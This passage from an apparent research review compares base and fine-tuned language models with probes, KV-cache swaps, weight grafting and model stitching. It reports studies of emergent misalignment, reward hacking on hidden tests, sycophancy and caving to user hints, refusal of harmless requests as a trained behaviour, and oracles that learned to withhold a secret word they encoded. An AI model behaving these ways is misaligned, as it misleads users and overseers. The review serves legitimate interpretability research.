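The emotion comparison applies the same vectors to both models. The vectors come from the finished model's activations, so any error would mainly affect the readings of the pre-trained model. Sofroniew and colleagues say they assume the vectors mean the same thing in both models, and they point to other evidence that Sonnet 4.5's representations are stable across post-training. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), relies on the same assumption when it describes the vectors as inherited from pre-training, with post-training shaping how they activate.

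If fine-tuning rotates the direction that represents a concept, a probe trained before fine-tuning picks up only part of the concept. If the old and new directions have a cosine similarity of 0.58, one unit of the concept registers as 0.58 on the old probe, plus or minus anything else that now lies along the old direction. A change in the probe's score could mean that the model represents the concept more weakly, or only that it represents the concept along a different direction.

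Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, encountered this problem with probes for truth. They trained models to play historical figures such as Darwin and had the models read short statements, including false claims that the figure would have believed and false claims on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. The 15 characters and eight categories of 120 statements each gave 14,400 combinations of character and statement. The researchers also studied models with emergent misalignment.

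Fine-tuning turned the truth direction by very different amounts. The cosine similarity between the directions before and after fine-tuning was about 0.58 for emergent misalignment in Llama 3.3 70B. It averaged 0.40 for *Open Character Training*, a longer procedure that trains a model on a written description of its character and on its own self-descriptions. Ordinary fine-tuning on in-character answers turned the direction less, with similarities of 0.82 in one comparison and about 0.97 in another.

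They therefore trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model and rescaled every probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true statements averaged 1. On this scale, emergent misalignment moved false claims about historical atrocities and their perpetrators 0.28 towards "true". Ordinary character training moved the figure's false beliefs by only 0.05. The original probe gave an equal or larger shift for emergent misalignment, so retraining the probe did not create that shift.

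The 0.28 and 0.05 figures are only loosely comparable because they come from different statements. The character models also received a system prompt describing their role, so the 0.05 measures the effect of fine-tuning with the text held fixed only if the base model read the same prompt.

For Open Character Training, the choice of probe changed the result. With either probe, scores for false claims that a figure would have believed rose relative to scores for those the figure would have rejected. But scores for modern truths that the figure would have rejected fell only with the retrained probe. That drop could be a real change that the old probe missed, or it could come from retraining the probe. Sturgeon and colleagues look for evidence of a real change in the models' answers, where the trained models denied modern truths more often.

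A probe can also fail when no weights have changed. The researchers trained their probes on plain statements and used them on statements in chat format. In the late layer used for most Llama results, a plain-text probe ranked a true statement above a false one 92 per cent of the time. In layers 24 to 30, it did no better than chance. A comparison between models therefore also needs a check that the probe works on the kind of text the models read.

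Retraining the oracle on the fine-tuned model can make it less reliable. Bersia and Gaintseva expected an oracle trained on a model with a secret word to become a specialist in that model, but found the opposite. For cooperative models trained only on the game, the oracle trained on the base model named the secret 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on models with other secrets and 35 per cent for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. Simple probes could still find the word inside these oracles even when they didn't name it, so the oracles had learned not to report it.

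Simple probes identified the secret almost perfectly in this experiment, even on unrelated prompts, but their training and test examples came from the same fine-tuned models. A probe could therefore succeed by distinguishing the models, without detecting the secret word.

### The same reply with a different speaker

A persona vector computed from sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers captures differences in the words as well as in the model's state. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removes the differences in words with *contrastive teacher forcing*. A model writes a response under a neutral system prompt, then reads it twice, once after a system prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as careful. The response tokens are identical both times, so any difference in their activations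 comes from the description of the speaker.

Nadaf changed part of the prompt to a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and kept its weights the same, so the comparison doesn't measure an effect of fine-tuning. It does provide activation directions that existed before the fine-tuning and don't depend on different answers. Nadaf extracted them in four domains, including medicine and computer code. In each domain, the main directions formed a four-dimensional subspace. The average overlap between domains was 0.51, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.001. The shared part was mostly distinct from comparable directions for writing style.

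Nadaf also intervened on these directions, because a difference in how a model encodes a response does not by itself change what the model writes. Fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7 per cent of answers to unrelated questions misaligned. The rate was zero when he removed the subspace from the activations throughout training, and 27.5 per cent when he instead removed a random subspace of the same size. When he added the subspace to the model without fine-tuning, up to 45.4 per cent of answers were misaligned.

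The first of these results is less specific than it appears, because the model also failed to learn to give bad advice in the training domain. Removing the subspace may have prevented it from playing any bad character. When Nadaf removed the same directions only after fine-tuning, while the model was writing, misalignment fell by just 36 per cent. The remaining misalignment may arise through other directions, or this later intervention may be weaker.

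## Moving stored prompt states between the two models

A fine-tuned model uses its changed weights first to process the prompt and then to write the answer. Loos and Eberle separate these two stages by having one model process the prompt and the other write the answer.

### One model processes the prompt, the other answers

In Loos and Eberle's experiment, the *source* model supplies the stored keys and values (the KV cache), and the *target* model generates an answer from them. The fine-tuned models are LoRA versions of the base model, so the target can use the source's cache without conversion. If the source and target were the same model, the swap would change nothing.

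The experiment has three levels, which differ in how much of the cache comes from the source:

1. *All but the last prompt token.* The target processes the last prompt token itself, and then everything it writes.
2. *The whole prompt.* Both models process the last prompt token. The target's prediction there determines the first token of the answer. The source's keys and values for the last prompt token then replace the target's.
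3. *Everything.* The same happens at each token of the answer. The target chooses the token, the source processes it, and the source's keys and values for it go into the cache.

The target always selects the words. The first token of the answer has the same probabilities at all three levels because the target computes them from the same stored states each time, so the levels can differ only from the second token on.

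Giving the base model the fine-tuned model's cache tests whether that cache is enough to produce the behaviour. The reverse swap tests whether the fine-tuned model relies on its own cache.

Loos and Eberle ran both tests on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, all of which had earlier training as assistants. They fine-tuned each model separately on 12 tasks, which they group into three classes:

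- *Conventions*: always answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step despite an instruction to give only the final number.
- *Dispositions*: broad misalignment after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, and sycophancy, which here means endorsing users' false claims.
- *Capabilities*: turning shipping lists into JSON records, parsing sentences into trees of labels, and writing Georgian and Hungarian words in phonetic symbols.

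Each task has 43 to 150 test prompts. With 20 completions per prompt, every reported rate is based on 860 to 3,000 answers.

### Which behaviours move with the cache

Most conventions and dispositions moved with the cache. The base model began to show them when it used the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model mostly lost them when it used the base model's. Capabilities mostly stayed with the model that generated the answer. Loos and Eberle sort the results into four groups:

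| | Fine-tuned model relies on its own cache | Fine-tuned model does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Its cache is sufficient for the base model** | German, lowercase, refusal, misalignment, sycophancy, step-by-step reasoning on the Qwen models | Step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
| **Its cache is not sufficient** | Misalignment on Qwen, if the last prompt token is left out | JSON records, sentence parsing, Georgian and Hungarian |

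On Qwen2.5, the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 7.2 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the base model. When the base model used the fine-tuned model's cache for every token, its rate rose to 4.8 per cent. LoRA models trained to be misaligned gave no misaligned answers when they used the base model's prompt cache.

These rates are low and depend on the test. Loos and Eberle used Wang and colleagues' grading rubric and counted an answer as misaligned if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for "evil". *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* finds that lengthening the test prompts substantially changes measured misalignment in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It is fairly clear that the cache can cause some misalignment in the base model, but the figures are too rough to say that two-thirds of the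 behaviour moved.

There were several exceptions. The fine-tuned cache made Qwen2.5 write without capitals only about 48 per cent of the time, and the reverse swap also only partly changed this behaviour. Llama still reasoned step by step without the fine-tuned cache, but its base model already did so fairly often. Sycophancy transferred more fully when the source model also processed the answer. The phonetic tasks transferred partially, unlike the other capabilities. The fine-tuned models could usually perform their tasks with the base model's prompt cache, but they did worse at JSON extraction and sentence parsing when the base model's states also replaced those of the answer.

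### Both halves are the work of the fine-tuned weights

Loos and Eberle call the first group in the table "behavior in the cache" and the last "behavior in the weights". These labels are easy to misread, because the fine-tuned weights also computed the cache. "Cache" refers to the effect of those weights on tokens the model has already processed, and "weights" to their effect while the model chooses the next token.

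Both models receive the same prompt, so any difference between their prompt caches comes from processing the same text differently. The experiment therefore divides the effect of the changed weights into an earlier and a later part, but doesn't compare that effect with the effect of different text.

The answers are generated text, though, so differences in the words already written still contribute to the measured rates. If the base model uses the German-speaking model's prompt cache and opens with a German word, that word makes further German more likely, even if the model makes no further use of the cache. A high rate of German answers shows that the cache can start the behaviour and that the behaviour then continues, but not how much the later German depends on the cache. To measure that, a researcher would have to supply the same opening words with each of the two models' caches.

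The source can also process the answer as it is written, while the target still chooses every token. This adds only the source's representation of the words already written, which made a difference for sycophancy. In JSON extraction, the base model could not produce correct records even when the fine-tuned weights had processed the whole prompt and every earlier token of the answer, which strengthens the negative result. The base model still lacked the fine-tuned computation at the position where it had to choose the next token.

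A cache can also carry text from one run to another if the source has written a different answer. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, moved caches between two characters played by the same Llama model, a terse nurse and an anxious coding bootcamp graduate. The graduate's cache came from a separate run in which she had already written her own reply, so the nurse received both the graduate's processing of the prompt and a record of her words.

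Sun and colleagues therefore added a control in which both characters process identical tokens and only their system prompts differ. The internal shift towards the graduate had the same direction and appeared in the same layers, so the imported words were not its only cause. Loos and Eberle's method avoids this problem because the source always processes the words the target has just chosen.

### The tokens that carry the shift

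Leaving out the last prompt token's stored state made a large difference to the dispositions. The first token of the answer has the same probabilities with or without that state, so the difference must come from later answer tokens attending to it.

To see which other positions matter, Loos and Eberle extended the borrowed part of the cache one token at a time. They teacher-forced the target on answers written by the source, and compared its next-token distributions with those of the two ordinary models on the same text:

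proximity to the fine-tuned model = D_B / (D_F + D_B)

D_B is the average KL divergence of the target's distributions from the base model's, and D_F is their divergence from the fine-tuned model's. The score is 0 if the target predicts exactly as the base model does and 1 if it predicts exactly as the fine-tuned model does.

When Qwen2.5 received the fine-tuned cache, the scores for several behaviours rose during the system prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. These included German, lowercase, and misalignment from financial and sports advice. The user's question mostly added little. The template tokens between the question and the answer shifted the scores further, moderately for most conventions and by a large amount for the dispositions.

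Qwen3.5 has no system prompt in these experiments, and almost the whole shift came after the user's question. When the fine-tuned model supplied the cache for everything up to the end of the question, the scores for conventions and dispositions were only 0.02 to 0.17.

These influential tokens are all the same in every training example. The training loss counted only the answer tokens, but those tokens attend to the prompt, so changing how the model represents the prompt is one way to lower the loss. A change at a token that never varies can help with every example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning "writes" the behaviour into such positions. Narrow fine-tuning also leaves traces in the first few tokens of unrelated text, which fits this explanation.

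The proximity score has two weaknesses. It is a ratio, so divergences of 0.1 and 0.3 give the same score as divergences of 0.001 and 0.003, although the second pair would hardly affect what the model writes. And a jump at a token doesn't prove that fine-tuning changed the computation at that token. The last prompt token attends to all the earlier ones, so its stored state may contain information that the fine-tuned weights computed at those tokens.

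### Stronger training changes the result

The main experiments use LoRA with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Loos and Eberle varied it for the German task on Qwen2.5, with the source supplying all but the last prompt token.

At every LoRA learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, the base model answered in German 78 to 97 per cent of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache. When the fine-tuned model used the base model's cache, it stopped answering in German at rates up to 10⁻⁵, but 64 per cent of its answers were still in German at 10⁻⁴ and 86 per cent at 2 × 10⁻⁴. At higher learning rates, the behaviour therefore depended less on how the model had processed the prompt.

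The rank of the LoRA correction made less difference. Even at rank 1, the fine-tuned cache produced German 68 to 70 per cent of the time. At the default learning rate, the fine-tuned model relied on its cache at every rank.

Full fine-tuning showed the same pattern at learning rates roughly eight times lower. At 10⁻⁵, the fully fine-tuned models still answered in German about 60 per cent of the time when using the base model's cache, and at 3 × 10⁻⁵ they did so 97 per cent of the time. At the higher rate, the base model answered in German only 21 per cent of the time when using the fine-tuned models' cache. Loos and Eberle conclude that such models express the behaviour mostly during generation. Alternatively, heavy training may have changed the cache so much that the base model could no longer use it properly.

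They also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on other tasks with Qwen2.5 and Llama, using a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for both methods. When using the base model's prompt cache, the fully fine-tuned models kept the conventions in 62 to 100 per cent of answers, and the LoRA models in 0 to 47 per cent. For sycophancy, the figures were 45 to 80 per cent with full fine-tuning and 9 to 24 per cent with LoRA.

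Misalignment didn't follow this pattern. The fully fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 5 to 8 per cent of the time. Using their prompt cache raised the base model's rate to at most 1 per cent, and using the base model's cache lowered the fine-tuned models' rate to at most 2 per cent. So most of the misalignment appeared only when the fine-tuned weights both processed the prompt and generated the answer. The claim that emergent misalignment is in the cache therefore applies to light LoRA training, and even there the strongest transfer on Qwen2.5 required the fine-tuned model to process the answer too.

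### Restoring alignment with the base model's prompt states

Loos and Eberle describe an earlier paper, published in 2026 by Jiachen Zhao and others, on the *piggyback hypothesis* that emergent misalignment spreads through the KV cache to questions outside the training domain. Zhao's team restored alignment by replacing the misaligned model's cache with the base model's at all positions before the user's question. The same swap made a model trained to give terse answers write long ones again, so the effect isn't specific to misalignment.

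The team also tested the hypothesis during training by adding a penalty that kept the keys and values at template positions close to the base model's. With the penalty, the unwanted behaviour spread less. This supports the hypothesis better than the swap alone, because it shows that restricting changes at those positions affects what the model learns.

The positions before the question may not matter equally in every model. In Loos and Eberle's tests on Qwen3.5, fine-tuned models given the base model's cache up to the end of the question still predicted almost exactly as before, with scores of 0.98 to 1.00. Replacing only the part of the cache before the question would probably have little effect in those models.

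*BLOCK-EM*, another 2026 paper that Loos and Eberle summarise, studied a model in which misalignment had returned despite a training-time defence. Replacing the model's states at the prompt positions with the base model's reduced the misalignment, most strongly in the earlier layers.

Reusing a base model's cache can also remove behaviour that developers want. Systems that serve several versions of one model sometimes share a prompt cache to save computation. *To Cache or Not to Cache* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) found that most of the assistant models tested became more harmful when they used the base model's cache. The reused values contributed more to this change than the reused keys.

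These studies address where in the prompt the change acts, not why narrow training produces a broad change. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* finds that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution for a model to learn than giving bad advice in only one domain. The two explanations are compatible, since the model could implement the general solution at the template tokens.

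### Narrow and broad generalization

A behaviour should spread widely if it depends on tokens that appear in every conversation, but should stay with a particular system prompt if it depends on that prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* by fine-tuning models under different system prompts. They cite a case OpenAI reported, in which training rewarded a chatbot for creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona and it later mentioned goblins in conversations where they were out of place.

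They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on each of four behaviours under each of 15 system prompts, which gave 120 models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, sycophancy and reward hacking, meaning here writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. *Narrowness* is the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. If a model mentions goblins 60 per cent of the time under the training prompt and 10 per cent under the others, its narrowness is 50 percentage points.

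According to the *persona hierarchy model*, the character a model has without a system prompt also influences how it behaves under every other prompt, so training that changes this default character should have broad effects. Zhao and colleagues measured how far a system prompt moves the model from its default by comparing activations at the last input token, averaged over 10,000 web texts. Greater distance, measured before any fine-tuning, predicted narrower generalization, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

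They then patched base-model activations into the fine-tuned models, one layer at a time, and ran each model under its own training prompt. They patched either the system prompt and the tokens that open the user's turn, or the tokens that open the assistant's turn. In narrowly generalizing models, the goblin behaviour depended mainly on the system prompt and user tokens. In a model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", where the behaviour had spread widely, it depended mainly on the assistant tokens. For reward hacking, the assistant tokens mattered more in most models, but the narrower the generalization, the more the system prompt mattered.

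This may help interpret the Qwen2.5 results. Loos and Eberle always used Qwen's default system prompt in their tests, so a behaviour tied to that prompt's words would have looked as general as one tied to the template. Testing the same models under a different system prompt would show how much of the behaviour depends on those words.

A small effect from patching one layer doesn't prove that a position is unimportant, because the fine-tuned weights in later layers can restore the behaviour. The patching results are also only a correlation across models, but Zhao and colleagues changed the distance directly too. They first trained a model under a "Playful Mentor" prompt to give the same answers it gave without a system prompt. When they then trained it on reward hacking under the mentor prompt, the narrowness was −0.1 points instead of 18.5, so the behaviour spread fully to the other prompts.

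Their method for keeping a behaviour narrow constrains the model's predictions rather than its keys and values. During fine-tuning, it penalises the KL divergence between the original and current models when neither has a system prompt. Without the penalty, Qwen models trained to mention goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt did so 56 per cent of the time under that prompt and 39 per cent under others. With the penalty, the rates were 61 and 4.5 per cent. A version for reinforcement learning reduced reward hacking from 42–55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

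### Using the fine-tuned weights at chosen positions

Replacing an activation discards everything the model had computed up to that point. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that this makes it hard to tell whether a component retrieves new information or only passes on what an earlier one found. They instead switch the weights, so that the model uses the fine-tuned weights at chosen token positions and the original weights everywhere else.

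They fine-tuned four models on facts about invented films, such as which actors appeared together. In the main test, the model reads a headline that names one actor and stops just before the co-star's name. It passes if the correct name is among its five most likely next tokens. A model that used the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer did nearly as well as the fully fine-tuned model. One that used them everywhere else gave almost no correct answers.

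Nief and colleagues describe two ways a model can retrieve a fact. It can add the new information while processing the actor's name, or recall it just before answering. In some models and sentences, one of these was enough. Within the recall step, they traced most of the effect in Gemma and Llama to the attention output matrix and the late feedforward layers, which transform each position's activation separately.

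For a one-token answer, using the fine-tuned weights everywhere except the last position is equivalent to giving the base model the fine-tuned cache for all but the last prompt token. In this setup, all of the four models except GPT2-XL gave almost no correct answers. Recalling the new facts, much like the capabilities in Loos and Eberle's tests, therefore generally required fine-tuned weights at the point where the model produced the answer. The pattern was weaker but still present in Gemma after training on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films.

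*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of a reasoning skill, suggests the same. The researchers told models what was in each of seven boxes, in statements such as "The apple is in Box F", and asked what one box contained. Llama-7B answered correctly 66 per cent of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic did so 82 per cent of the time. When the researchers neutralised all but 72 of Llama's attention heads, it was still as accurate. The same 72 heads recovered 88 or 89 per cent of the arithmetic models' accuracy.

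Prakash and colleagues then introduced *cross-model activation patching*, which copies activations from a fine-tuned model into the base model on the same input. Copying the outputs of the heads that locate the right box and the heads that fetch its contents improved Llama's accuracy. Copying only the fetching heads' outputs raised it to the level of the fine-tuned models. Both groups of heads act at the last token, where the model makes its prediction.

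They conclude that fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism the base model already had. The overlap between the heads supports this more strongly than the patching result does. The fetching heads carry the answer itself, so copying their output may give the base model the correct object without improving its ability to find it.

Whether a transfer works can also depend on which model the states come from. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a direction for refusal taken from the post-trained model worked in the base model, but one taken from the base model had little effect in the post-trained model. For judgements of truth, base-model states nearly always worked in the post-trained model, while post-trained states often failed in the base model. A single successful transfer is therefore not enough to show that two models share a representation.

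### Combinations that neither model produces

In all these experiments, one model continues from states that another set of weights produced. If the behaviour doesn't transfer, the states may not encode it, or the receiving model may be unable to use them.

The clearest sign of such a mismatch is in Loos and Eberle's parsing task. When the fine-tuned models used the base model's cache for every token, including their own answers, 17 to 41 per cent of the answers fell into repetition loops. The drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that the skill was stored in the cache that was replaced. Elsewhere, loops were rare, and answers on the conventions and sycophancy tasks were about as coherent as usual.

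Nief and colleagues found that their mixed models sometimes gave most of the probability to common words such as "the". In Sun and colleagues' experiment, replacing the cache in all layers produced the most words typical of the graduate, but also phrases such as "three months, three months, three months". Replacing only the middle layers still produced the graduate's vocabulary, with less repetition. Counting a persona's typical words can therefore make a damaged reply look like a successful transfer.

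The contrast between conventions and capabilities also depends on the choice of tasks. Loos and Eberle note that a suitable prompt can produce all the conventions in the base model, so the cache only has to activate something the base model can already do. The JSON task uses names and codes that appear only in the training data, and the parsing task has 117 intents and 77 slot labels to learn. Whether the base model already has the necessary information may therefore matter more than whether a behaviour counts as style or skill.

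The scoring adds to the contrast because a JSON record passes only if every field is correct. If the base model got each of ten fields right 70 per cent of the time, independently, fewer than 3 per cent of its records would pass. A score of zero therefore doesn't rule out partial transfer.

Loos and Eberle tested only models with up to eight billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the division between classes holds for larger models or broader training. The results also don't set a limit on what a cache can contain. Loos and Eberle cite other work in which caches trained specifically for the purpose gave frozen models reasoning accuracy comparable to fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on a new skill doesn't produce such a cache, perhaps because the training doesn't require the original weights to be able to use it.

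## Judgements about a given text: what is represented and what is answered

In the cache experiments, the receiving model wrote whole answers, so its own earlier words helped produce the behaviour. A one-word judgement avoids this. The researcher supplies a text and a question about it, and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers before the model has written anything. Any difference between two models given the same prompt is then a fixed-text effect. Fine-tuning could produce this effect by changing what the model represents about the text, or by changing only the *readout*, the term Laubrock (2026) uses in *Represented but misread* for how the model turns that representation into an answer.

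### Sensitivity and criterion

Laubrock asked six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. The score for each text was the log-probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human", averaged over both orders of the options.

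Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates two properties of such scores. Suppose two AI texts score −0.5 and −2, and two human texts score −1 and −3. All the scores are negative, so the model answers "human" every time and is right half the time. But there are four ways to pair an AI text with a human text, and in three of them the AI text has the higher score. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures this ordering:

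d′ = √2 × z(share of pairs in the right order)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A share of 0.75 gives a d′ of 0.95, and a share of 0.5, which is chance, gives zero. Adding 4 to every score would make the model answer "AI" every time, but it would leave d′ unchanged and move only the *criterion*, the model's tendency to give one answer rather than the other.

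The distinction matters here because in 23 of 36 conditions the models gave the same answer to more than 95 per cent of the texts, so accuracy would have been almost uninformative. A negative d′ means that AI texts usually score as less AI-like than human ones, which a shift in the criterion cannot cause.

### Worse at authorship, better at negation

Linear probes on the activations at the last prompt token separated AI from human texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did as well or better, so the probes may have detected little more than vocabulary and style.

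The models' own answers reflected this information poorly. After post-training, Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, so it put only 24 per cent of pairs in the right order.

Laubrock gave both versions of each model the same plain prompt, without a chat template, so that only the weights differed. Sensitivity was lower after post-training in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change over the six model families was −0.34, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.56 to −0.11. For a model starting at chance, a fall of that size would lower the share of correctly ordered pairs from 50 to about 40 per cent. Two of the families barely changed. Over three wordings of the prompt, the average change was −0.29, but sensitivity fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

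Laubrock put 16 correctly labelled examples in the prompt to test whether post-training had taught the models the wrong signs of AI text. The examples raised sensitivity in most conditions, but the post-trained models still did worse than their base models in all five comparisons. A mistake that examples can correct therefore doesn't account for the difference.

The criterion also changed. If a prompt raises the stated share of AI texts from 20 to 80 per cent, the prior odds that a text is AI-written rise 16-fold, so an ideal observer would add ln 16, or 2.77, to every score. The base models added 6 to 51 per cent of that amount. Five of the six post-trained models added 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount, although their scores were also more extreme in general.

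Other researchers can't check the authorship results on the same texts. The students who wrote the chat messages have not been asked to consent to publication, the newspaper texts are confidential, and the textbook summaries are under copyright. Laubrock therefore added a task with public data, judging whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. The table gives the d′ of the answers, which can be at most 4.54 with 748 pairs of statements.

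| Model | Textbook authorship, base | Textbook authorship, post-trained | Negated statements, base | Negated statements, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.01 | −0.49 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.64 | 0.68 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.55 | −0.02 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.44 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.01 | 0.39 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

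Probes separated true from false negated statements perfectly in all six base models, but four of these models answered poorly. Post-training corrected their answers. The figures for the Gemma base models are less reliable because these models put less than a third of the probability on the two answer words. The one increase in the authorship columns is likewise less reliable.

The base models of OLMo 2 and Apertus seem to have ignored the word "not". In both, a probe trained on statements without negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", ranked false negated statements above true ones. The probe apparently detected whether the city and the country belong together. After supervised fine-tuning, a new probe trained in the same way ranked the true negated statements above the false ones.

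### Stitching models together

To find which training stage produced these changes, Laubrock examined OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose developers released a checkpoint, or saved version, after each stage. In both models, the fall on the textbook summaries occurred during supervised fine-tuning, and later stages added little.

*Model stitching* combines the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another. The upper layers receive the lower layers' activations unchanged, which is possible because both checkpoints descend from the same pre-trained weights.

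How well a hybrid of the base and fine-tuned models judged depended mainly on its lower layers, so fine-tuning changed more than the last steps of processing. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a sensitivity (d′) of 0.43, and the fine-tuned model −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned model reached 0.59, while the opposite hybrid fell to −0.50. In OLMo 2, taking the lower 16 layers from the base model restored the base model's sensitivity, and taking the lower 6 from the fine-tuned model produced the whole fall.

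Two of the Apertus figures and 10 of 36 hybrids on this task fell outside the range of the original models, so stitching can create effects that neither original model has. Hybrids of the same checkpoints judged plain factual statements normally, but those judgements were far from chance and harder to disturb. On the chats, early base layers removed the effect of fine-tuning, but early fine-tuned layers did not produce it. Stitching shows that the early weights can carry the difference into another network, but not that they cause it in the original one.

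Stitching replaces the activations at every position, so it can't show where in the prompt a change acts. To find out, Laubrock patched activations between the checkpoints at selected positions. At layer 16, patching the positions of the text being judged changed almost nothing in either direction. Patching the question and answer cue after the text transferred the whole difference in Apertus, from 0.43 to −0.42 in one direction and from −0.04 to 0.41 in the other. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

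This fits the finding from KV-cache patching that the template tokens after the user's question carry much of a fine-tuned behaviour. Laubrock's prompts contained no chat template, so these positions may matter because they are where the model starts the task.

But fine-tuning may have changed the representation of the text despite a null result at layer 16, because information from the text has already reached later positions in the layers below. When Laubrock patched 12 layers, the text's own activations carried between 22 and 64 per cent of the difference at several layers up to the twelfth in Apertus, and none of it at any layer in OLMo 2.

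Probes gave similar evidence: at the text positions, a probe trained on one version of a model worked almost as well on the other. Most of these probes scored near the maximum, which could hide small changes, but the result also held for the chats, where scores were lower. At the last prompt token, probes transferred much less well. In four of the six families, even probes newly trained on the post-trained model found less information there than before post-training on at least one set of texts, so the drop wasn't only due to old probes failing to transfer.

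For the negated statements, stitching located the repair mainly in layers 9 to 16. In all four models that Laubrock traced, the positions after the statement carried the repair from about the middle of the network onward. The models differed in the earlier layers. In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement alone into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82 per cent of the repair. The highest figures for the other models were 45 per cent in Gemma 3 12B, 23 per cent in Apertus and 19 per cent in Gemma 3 4B.

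The result for OLMo 2 was nearly as strong when the question came after the statement, which meant the model read the statement before knowing its task. Fine-tuning had evidently changed how the model encodes a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could use the new encoding.

### Adding 2,000 labelled judgements

The direction of the change may depend on the training data. Laubrock searched the data used to fine-tune OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. A pattern search can miss such requests, so he also ran a training experiment.

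He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations, alone or with about 2,000 authorship judgements of German news texts. The labels on these judgements were correct, random or based on the stereotype that formal texts come from AIs. The table shows the d′ of the answers, averaged over three runs.

| Texts judged | No added judgements | Correct labels | Stereotyped labels | Random labels |
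|---|---|---|---|---|
| News not used in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Correct labels made the model much better at judging news and textbook summaries but worse than chance on the chats, while the probes at the text positions barely changed. The chat judgements reversed because features that mark a text as AI-written in the news can mark it as human-written in a chat. Even word-frequency classifiers trained on the news rank the chats in the wrong order.

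Laubrock checked this explanation message by message. He trained a probe on news texts in the base model, before the fine-tuning, and applied it to the chats. The probe's scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels and at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. The correct-label models' answers correlated at 0.32 to 0.43 with those of the word-based classifiers. The correct-label models had apparently learned to answer from a feature that the base model already represented, and they kept using it where it led to wrong answers.

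The experiment doesn't explain the original fall in sensitivity. Fine-tuning on the 20,000 conversations alone left the judgements close to the base model's, while the developers' full fine-tuning on about 940,000 lowered them on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries.

### Attention heads that follow a user's hint

Researchers have also studied one-word judgements in which a cue in the prompt misleads the model. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, gave models multiple-choice questions with cues towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". They call it *caving* when a model that answers correctly without the cue switches to the option the cue suggests.

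They looked for the attention heads responsible by patching in outputs from the same question without the cue. In three of five models, patching eight heads reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the switches, across four kinds of cue. Patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 per cent. In one of the other two models, the effect was spread over more heads.

Copying the base model's query and output weights for these heads into a fine-tuned model left caving almost unchanged, which suggests that assistant training did not build cue-following into the heads' weights. This test replaced only some of the weights, and the copied heads still received their input from fine-tuned layers. But most of the pre-trained models already caved in plain text. In chat format they seldom answered correctly, so they had few right answers to abandon. Comparing the models only in chat format therefore makes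 assistant training look like the origin of caving.

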